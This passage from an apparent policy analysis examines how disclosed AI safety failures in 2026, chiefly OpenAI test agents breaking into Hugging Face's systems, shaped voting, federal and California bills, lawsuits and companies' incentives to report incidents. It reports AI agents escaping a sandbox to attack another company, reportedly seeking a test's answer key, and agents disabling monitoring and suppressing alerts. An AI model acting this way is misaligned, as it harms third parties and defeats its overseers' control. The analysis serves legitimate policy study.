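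The 2026 midterm elections show that people's views on AI regulation may not decide how they vote. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans supported stricter AI regulation, which President Trump had resisted. Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates in November. Many voters also had no clear party to choose on this issue. In an AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults said they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten said they trusted both equally.

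The main evidence that AI affected votes is an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) states that concerns about AI played a "seminal role" in the elections, then quotes this figure. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

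The exit poll cannot support a claim about safety failures, because its question combined AI with data centres. A voter who opposed a nearby data centre would have given the same answer as one who feared rogue agents, so the share who gave real weight to AI itself could be anywhere between zero and 56%. Many of those who did may have been thinking about jobs. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% thought it could get out of control.

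Accounts differ on what the question covered. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered AI and data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the same result (23% "crucial" and 33% "major") but says the question was about data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar share for "AI data centers". The two networks have traditionally shared exit-poll interviews, so their results may not be independent.

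Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centres have little to do with how AI models behave. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, of whom 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, which could include concern about safety failures among other things. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also ties the issue to the cost of living and electricity bills.

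Some people see data centres as a stand-in for AI because they are the part of the industry voters can see. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and their anger about energy prices. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, which gives some support for a connection. But Annenberg's results suggest that the connection is weak, because opposition to data centres rose by almost 12 points in the months before the breach without any detectable rise in pessimism about AI.

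Asking whether something was a "major factor" also makes many issues look decisive, because voters can say yes to all of them. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living. When voters had to choose the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first, followed by the state of democracy. In a separate AP survey, more than half of voters called corruption "crucial" (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*). NBC's figure for AI and data centres was 23%. That is high for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but AI and data centres were clearly not the main issue.

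Voters who call an issue crucial may not have changed their vote because of it. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. In the August survey, opposition to data centres was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic after the researchers adjusted for partisanship, ideology and demographic differences. This is better evidence than the raw exit poll, although some voters may have taken their opinion of data centres from a candidate they already liked. The finding is also only about data centres, so it is not evidence of how safety failures affect voters.

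Voters had a more direct say in 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres, and sided against the industry in all but one. These results are harder to dismiss than stated opinions, but the measures dealt with construction and energy use, not with how companies train or test their models.

To learn whether safety failures affect votes, pollsters would have to ask about them separately from data centres and jobs. Better still, they could ask people to choose between invented candidates who differ on AI safety and on other issues. Even a small effect could decide a close race. If 2% of voters switched from one candidate to the other because of a story like the Hugging Face breach, the margin would change by four points.

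## How lawmakers use disclosed failures

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced a bill and cited the breach as a reason to pass it. They had a draft ready before the breach became public. Many other proposals that lawmakers promoted after the summer's failures also predate them. This makes it hard to tell how much disclosure changed the law and how much it gave lawmakers a better argument for what they already wanted.

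### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains his theory, in which policy develops in three streams: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that need support, and politics, which includes the strength of the parties, the demands of interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. When the streams come together, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to get their proposal onto the agenda. An event can supply the problem, but lawmakers still need a workable proposal and enough votes to pass it.

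Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gives a narrower definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody knows beforehand how much attention they will attract.

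The Hugging Face breach roughly fits this definition. It did limited damage but suggested that worse was possible, and lawmakers found out who was responsible at about the same time as everyone else. Unlike an earthquake, though, an AI safety failure can be known to a developer before the public, and the developer can choose when to disclose it. Some of OpenAI's staff had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet. A developer that released such news in small pieces over several months might never cause a focusing event.

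Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy area, and that interest groups then often try to widen or contain the debate. These events lead to new laws less reliably. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 visibly damaged the Alaskan coast and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less tangible effects, and Birkland found that it led to fewer concrete results because nuclear politics was already polarised. School shootings get much attention but seldom change the law, since each side uses them to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of a problem usually has to accumulate first.

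Birkland's work implies that the disclosure would quickly put the breach on lawmakers' agenda and start an argument about what it meant. Kingdon's theory implies that the first bills would probably be ones that already existed, and that none would pass while the leaders who controlled the agenda opposed them. Events up to early December 2026 match these predictions, but they are a weak test because most bills in Congress fail regardless of the news.

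### Official responses from July to December

The table lists the main responses. Its last column shows whether the proposal existed before July 16, when Hugging Face announced the breach.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Did the text or its backers cite the breach? | Older than the announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | The sponsors did, but the text does not | Yes, the draft bears the date July 13 |
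| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23 | The text has no section giving reasons | Yes, it grew out of a June draft |
| California legislative hearing | August 10 | Yes, an official testified about it | No |
| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | September | Yes, the breach is its subject | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced September 9 | The sponsors did | Apparently not |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed by September 9 | OpenAI endorsed them because of a jump in AI capabilities | Yes, both date from 2025 |
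| Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Letter reported September 15 | The letter cites "rogue AI agent swarms" | Yes, it dates from 2025 |
| White House accord | Signed in September | No clear link | No |

Only one of the six bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act, seems to have originated after the breach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the Kill Switch Act. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, although the draft came first. The attack ended on July 13, so they could hardly have written the draft in response.

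Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also used the later incidents to press for a vote on their existing bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote to congressional leaders that recent hacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

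California's hearing and Hawley's inquiry were more direct responses. Legislators can hold a hearing or send questions without a finished proposal or a majority, so these are usually the quickest ways to react. At the California hearing, a state official confirmed that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the breach. The bills closest to passage did not address SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, though they might help prevent another breach by improving audits. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

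OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, along with a bill on children's use of chatbots and another on screening orders for synthetic genes. Governor Newsom had signed two of the four the day before, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

Later in September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The article connects the accord with the autumn's debate about the pace of AI development and does not mention Hugging Face. Trump had encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, which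 may have made it easier for executives who had just called for binding rules to sign.

Congress had passed none of the federal bills by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, although Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended in January. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas should become law, whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a new Senate committee on AI.

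Some members did prepare for future failures. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. According to Lau and colleagues, when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out why and advise Congress. This could help lawmakers respond faster, but the informal group depends on what companies and officials are willing to tell it.

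### Would the bills have covered the breach?

Lawmakers can cite a failure in a bill that would not apply to it. The table compares the three federal bills that would require developers to report incidents. Moran wrote one of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, before the Hugging Face breach became public.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date on the text | July 13, 2026 | July 22, 2026 | June 23, 2026 |
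| Who receives reports | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Failures during tests | Excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing" | Excludes only deception in a test designed to produce it | Excludes some behaviour in tests designed to produce it |
| Government power to stop a model | After a covered incident | When there is an imminent catastrophic risk | None |
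| Breach reportable? | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers four kinds of incident: a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, hides something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, escapes its operator's control, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Loss of control counts even if nobody gets hurt, so the bill is broader than SB 53 in this respect. But an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

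OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face. A government lawyer could argue that the bill's testing exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live systems are clearly not one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test it had given them.

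Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the further problem that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while OpenAI had never released the model it says was involved. The bill's text is less clear, because it defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, which must exceed $100 million. The requirement to offer such a system to others applies to the developer, which must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI presumably qualifies because of its commercial models, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the breach. One could therefore read the bill as applying to unreleased models once their developer is covered.

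Homeland Security could not remove the testing exclusion by regulation, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not the definition of an incident.

A kill switch might not have helped much. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, but it did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after the attack ended. A legal duty to be able to shut a model down is more useful when the developer knows about the misbehaviour while it is still happening.

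*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also mentions the Commerce Department's use of an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had advanced hacking abilities. The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems in both cases. But under the bill, Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, and a model's hacking ability alone is not a covered incident. As introduced, the bill does not clearly fit either case. A few amendments could fix this, and members of Congress often rewrite bills in committee.

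The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a U.S. House bill, fits the breach better. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It copies SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, but drops the requirement that someone die or be injured before a developer has to report stolen model weights or a loss of control. It does not exclude a loss of control during a test. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred.

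OpenAI would arguably even have had to file a report in May, when staff noticed agents getting onto the internet, because the bill does not define "loss of control". But the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53. The breach alone would probably not have met that standard. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. That might have prevented Commerce from using export law against Anthropic's models.

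Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, may fit best, although it is the oldest of the three. It specifically covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to bypass safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that arose solely because a test was designed to bring it out, provided that the model was not in public use and the behaviour did not suggest that it would act similarly in public use. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to make agents escape, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public.

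The bill also covers near-misses in which luck or a third party prevented serious harm. That provision could also have been relevant, because Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. But the Commerce Department would first have to designate which models the bill covers, and a near-miss would count only if it could have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

Legislators may have excluded tests because they feared that developers would run fewer of them to avoid reporting the results. This reasoning assumes that a failure in a test harms nobody outside it, which the Hugging Face breach disproved. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors used the breach to promote the bill but had not adapted the bill to it by late November, when Broadband Breakfast still quoted the exclusion.

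### One breach, several remedies

Supporters of very different measures have cited the same failures. Lieu wants companies and the government to be able to shut models down. Hawley and Blumenthal want federal evaluations because they consider industry-led ones insufficient. Through the Stop Rogue AI Act, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control agents. According to WLRN, the guidelines would cover how organisations can track agents, verify who built them and check whether their actions fall within accepted uses.

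In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposes another remedy, which would require a developer to give an organisation prompt written notice if a model bypassed its security without permission and significantly accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or information. The duty would apply during development and testing, so it would cover the Hugging Face breach more clearly than the Kill Switch Act does. It would not require the developer to tell the public.

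These proposals respond to different parts of the breach. A lawmaker could reasonably cite it as evidence that agents are hard to trace, that developers test them carelessly or that victims find out too late, and one law could address several of these problems. But the lawmaker should also be able to explain what the proposed rule would have changed in July. Requirements to notify victims and to report failures in tests meet that standard better than a shutdown requirement does.

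Some supporters of the Kill Switch Act back it for nearly opposite reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks reliable controls will let American companies move faster, while Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Such a broad coalition may help the bill pass, but it could split when Congress has to decide how strict the rules should be.

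How lawmakers describe a failure affects which remedy seems natural. Lieu and Moran's announcement said that GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue" and did not mention the research prototype that had carried out most of the breach. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) attributed the attack to ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product. A shutdown rule for public products seems sensible if one of them attacked another company, but lawmakers should focus more on how developers run internal tests if an experimental model that no customer could use carried out most of the attack.

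Lawmakers may also rely on an explanation that investigators later revise. On August 14, 2026, Lieu wrote in *AI is already too powerful* that the model had broken out to find the test's answer key. Twelve days later, METR and Redwood reported a different reason for the breakout.

### Federal rules, state rules or neither

In his September post, Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory national regulation before adjourning. He argued that voluntary commitments were no longer enough because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's new Astra model was much more capable. Shah's Reuters article, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, also linked his call to OpenAI's rogue agents. Lehane did not name Hugging Face, but some of his proposals closely match what happened there.

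OpenAI already supported national rules before Hugging Face's announcement. The day before it, on July 15, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that state laws could lay the groundwork for a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described it that month as a backup strategy, adopted because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing. OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal framework built on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety in return for national rules.

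The September post therefore changed OpenAI's position, though less than the headlines suggested. Lehane said that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills and had reconsidered. He also wanted the duties to apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable models. This would spare small developers but include OpenAI, so it is not an obvious attempt to burden competitors. OpenAI would still benefit from one set of rules that it had helped to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned in June that the blueprint's most important requirements depended on unstated prerequisites.

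Sponsors of state laws argue that Congress may take years to act and could then block states from acting. On June 16, before the breach, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on state AI rules in the Great American AI Act, a draft that later developed into the FRONTIER Act. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

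Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from complying with many versions of the same duty. Lehane adds that federal officials could set consistent standards for independent assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. Lieu accepts that federal rules can replace weaker state ones, but he wants states to be free to set stricter ones. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within 24 hours.

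The FRONTIER Act as introduced is closer to a ceiling, since it would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and audits. It is unclear whether SB 53 would survive, because "new" could mean duties created after the federal law or any duty that goes beyond it. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

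Both supporters and opponents of preemption can cite the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 did not cover it, and the FRONTIER Act probably would have, so supporters can say that Congress offers something better than the state law it would displace. Opponents can reply that SB 53's definition looked reasonable to its drafters less than a year before the breach, and that the next failure may reveal a gap in the federal definition. If states cannot add duties of their own, everyone will have to wait for Congress or a federal agency to close that gap.

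President Trump rejected the premise of these proposals. In his September "hoax" post, linked in Solender's article, he also claimed that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and that AI and data centres would be the greatest source of economic development in history. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder version of the argument, saying Congress should not "smother American innovation".

Concern about China is a real argument against rules that slow American developers but not foreign ones. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to report break-ins, because reporting costs little and need not delay a model's release. Trump's prediction that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry is also hard to apply to the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules. It applies better to a long suspension of a company's main product. His administration seemed to partly accept this distinction between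 reporting rules and rules that slow developers in October, when it demanded immediate incident reports after Anthropic's disclosures, though it did not ask Congress for a law.

### Whether disclosure made the difference

Frontier AI legislation was advancing before July 2026. California and New York enacted their laws in 2025, and Lehane's July 15 post describes Illinois as the latest state to advance one. In Congress, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also date from 2025. Lieu and Obernolte introduced a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals in April 2026, and the drafts behind the FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts followed in June and July. The number of bills introduced each month might rise after the breach, but some of the increase would come from proposals already in progress.

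If Hugging Face and OpenAI had kept the breach secret, members of Congress would probably still have introduced the Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills that summer. Lieu would have had a weaker example and perhaps a smaller audience. California's officials would not have had to explain why SB 53 did not cover the breach, and Hawley could not have opened his inquiry. Disclosure therefore seems to have clearly affected oversight and the arguments for regulation. There is much less evidence that it changed the contents of bills, and by early December it had not led to a federal statute.

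Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is the best candidate for a change in a bill's content prompted by a disclosed failure. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would expand the reporting of safety incidents. But it would also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help to build new AI systems, and these additions had little to do with Hugging Face. Trahan published the outline just after an election that gave her party control of both chambers, so she needed Obernolte's agreement less than she had in July.

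Solender credits warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI staff with giving existing bills "new life" in September. WLRN puts more emphasis on the Hugging Face breach. The two explanations are compatible, since a warning about losing control of AI sounds more credible after agents have broken into another company. But Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace came within days of the new activity in Congress, while the breach had been public for about seven weeks by then.

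The midterm elections gave Democrats a reason to emphasise AI, but the clearest evidence of voters' anger concerned data centres, and many people worried about jobs. A legislator could respond to both concerns without supporting incident reporting. In November and December, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset added to the pressure on Congress and, according to AP, increased the sense of urgency about AI. The scandal mainly concerned chip exports, however, not the behaviour of models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about federal rules because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed laws.

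The effect of any one disclosure is also hard to separate from that of the others. By August 6, Anthropic and Meta had reported failures too, and Rep. Ted Lieu said that the continuing hacks made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Google and Anthropic disclosed further cases over the next two months. DeLeo and colleagues think that such an accumulation is more likely to open a policy window than a single event. A lawmaker who changed position in October might have been responding to all of these incidents together.

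A better test would measure attention directly. DeLeo and colleagues did this for epidemics by counting mentions of diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates in Congress, and in the *New York Times*. Researchers could count mentions of particular AI failures in the same way and compare them with mentions of data centres, jobs and staff warnings. They could also compare drafts of bills from before and after each disclosure to see whether legislators changed any definitions. This would not prove what caused a vote, but it would be more informative than a list of bills whose sponsors mention Hugging Face.

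Lehane wrote in September that the policy window was open. The problem was widely recognised and there were several proposals, but the president and the Speaker opposed quick action, so in Kingdon's terms the window was only partly open. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a related theory in which policy can stay the same for long periods because a "policy monopoly" controls how people define an issue and who can act on it. The Speaker has some of that power because he decides which bills get a vote, and the November elections will transfer it to the Democrats in January 2027.

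The Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass a law that Trump and most Republicans oppose. They will have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

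## How the consequences of disclosure affect later disclosure

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to the summer's failures, but federal and state officials had subpoenaed two of the companies that disclosed them, and California had sued OpenAI. The subpoenas and the lawsuit might make other developers more careful, more secretive, or both.

### When disclosure pays

A company that cares only about money will disclose a failure if it expects silence to cost more:

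*q* × *F* > *D*

Here *q* is the chance that someone else discovers the failure, *F* is the cost of being found out, and *D* is the cost of disclosing. These costs include fines, legal fees and lost customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing a failure would cost a developer $40 million, while staying silent and being found out would cost $100 million. If the chance of being found out is 25%, the expected cost of silence is $25 million, so the developer stays silent. The table shows three changes that would each reverse this decision.

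| Change | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% × $100 million = $25 million | $40 million | Silence |
| An $80 million penalty for concealment | 25% × $180 million = $45 million | $40 million | Disclosure |
| A safe harbour that halves the cost of disclosing | $25 million | $20 million | Disclosure |
| Better outside detection, which doubles the chance of discovery | 50% × $100 million = $50 million | $40 million | Disclosure |

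A penalty for concealment has to be large to deter it, because the company pays only if it gets caught. In this example, any penalty below $60 million would leave silence cheaper than disclosure. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $250,000 to the expected cost of silence.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model of how hard companies work to prevent harm. In the model, the extra effort that a reporting duty produces depends on the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a usable form, multiplied by the scale of the consequences for the company when it does. A duty that captures 5% of incidents would therefore need consequences ten times as large to have the same effect as one that captures 50%.

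Lawsuits can make both disclosure and silence more expensive. If the developer in the example faced another $20 million in legal costs whether it disclosed or got caught, the expected cost of silence would be 25% × $120 million, or $30 million, and disclosure would cost $60 million. The advantage of silence would double from $15 million to $30 million. Liability that is the same for companies that disclose and companies that get caught therefore discourages disclosure, unless discovery is certain.

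The inequality fits some of the 2026 cases better than others. OpenAI had to assume that Hugging Face would trace the breach to it, since Hugging Face already had the address of one of OpenAI's servers. Google did not publicly disclose its three break-ins until a newspaper asked about them. But most of Anthropic's visa applications had gone unnoticed for about 13 months when the company found and disclosed them. Anthropic may have valued its reputation for openness, which makes disclosure less damaging on balance, or its staff may have thought disclosure was right.

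### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, and on September 30 he announced a subpoena to OpenAI. CBS News reported that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other incidents involving the company's models. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' activity on two federal agencies' websites. That disclosure may have widened the inquiry, but the only evidence is the timing.

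California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one of them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

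The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. Local governments in California used the same doctrine against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. The other remedies could matter more. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force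 the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments.

Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that some may have been minor. OpenAI may have supplied the figure in response to the subpoena. If so, it shows what companies disclose under legal pressure, but not what happens to them when they volunteer information. The public seems to have learned the figure from the lawsuit.

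The state also uses OpenAI's own publications against it. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs before the breach, and OpenAI had largely admitted this in August.

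OpenAI knew that California was investigating when it published both autumn reports, so the subpoena did not stop it from publishing damaging findings. But a company under subpoena may expect the state to find out anyway, which gives it less reason to stay silent. Better evidence of the lawsuit's effect will be whether OpenAI keeps publishing such findings now that these have appeared in a complaint.

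OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the company's technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. His complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models entered other organisations' systems, but none of them is a named defendant. Google is so far better off than OpenAI in this respect, although it disclosed less and did so later. This fits Arnold and Llerena's prediction in July that companies which volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

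However, the breach of Hugging Face was more serious than the other developers' known cases, and OpenAI's staff had seen warnings. Bonta's complaint is about OpenAI's testing and its assurances to the public, and does not fault the company for publishing reports. He accuses OpenAI in the complaint of a lack of transparency, and *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and been transparent. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the questions and any answers.

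The case is also an imperfect test of whether companies are penalised for candour through liability, because Hugging Face had made the breach public before OpenAI said anything. No court has ruled on the claims yet, but if OpenAI loses, how the judge sets the penalties could matter to other developers as much as the verdict. Under California law, judges must consider how serious and wilful the violations were, and a judge could count prompt disclosure in a company's favour.

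### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, and such investigations can end in civil penalties.

The FTC's inquiry seems to have begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the breach (Walker 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says only that the inquiry opened in the summer. If Walker is right, OpenAI's disclosure cannot have caused the inquiry.

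Disclosures probably affected what the FTC asked for. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing Axios, that the subpoenas sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and content about privacy policies. These would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The FTC also planned to seek testimony from top executives and later send demands to other AI companies. If it sends those demands, companies that disclosed less will still face some scrutiny.

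### Liability and safe harbours

A candid incident report can become evidence in court, so even companies that have done nothing wrong may hesitate to write one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that unclear liability can discourage thorough reporting. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks the effort to collect safety data will probably stall unless companies' legal and engineering departments work together more closely.

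A safe harbour would make disclosure less damaging to developers. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from some liability to overcome their reluctance to disclose. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near-misses liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators.

One objection to giving developers immunity for failures they report is that it protects negligence. If a developer could avoid a lawsuit by filing a report, it might run a dangerous test, report the damage and leave the victims to bear the losses. It would also have less reason to prevent the damage. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* presents a model in which liability for actual harm makes companies work harder at prevention, and this direct effect does not depend on evidence that the company controls. A broad safe harbour could therefore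 improve the record of failures but also make them more common.

A law can reduce this conflict by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally keeps the reports it requires out of court and stops governments from basing enforcement solely on information from those reports. If the same rule had applied to OpenAI, a confidential report to an agency would have been protected, but Hugging Face could still have sued using its own server records.

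Under such a rule, companies will sometimes escape punishment because the only good evidence was in their own report. That is easier to accept for a near-miss, which has no victim to compensate, than for a break-in at another company. Lawmakers could also deny protection to companies that report late, leave out important facts or repeat a failure they have already reported.

Protection is less useful if a company does not know whether it has to report. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Herbosch suggests this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain. OpenAI had also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. California's complaint cites access to non-public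 data on Australian government websites that month, apparently the same event.

### The incentive to look less

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for failures. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is deciding whether to review its old transcripts. The review would cost $2 million and would have a 50% chance of uncovering a failure with the costs given in that example.

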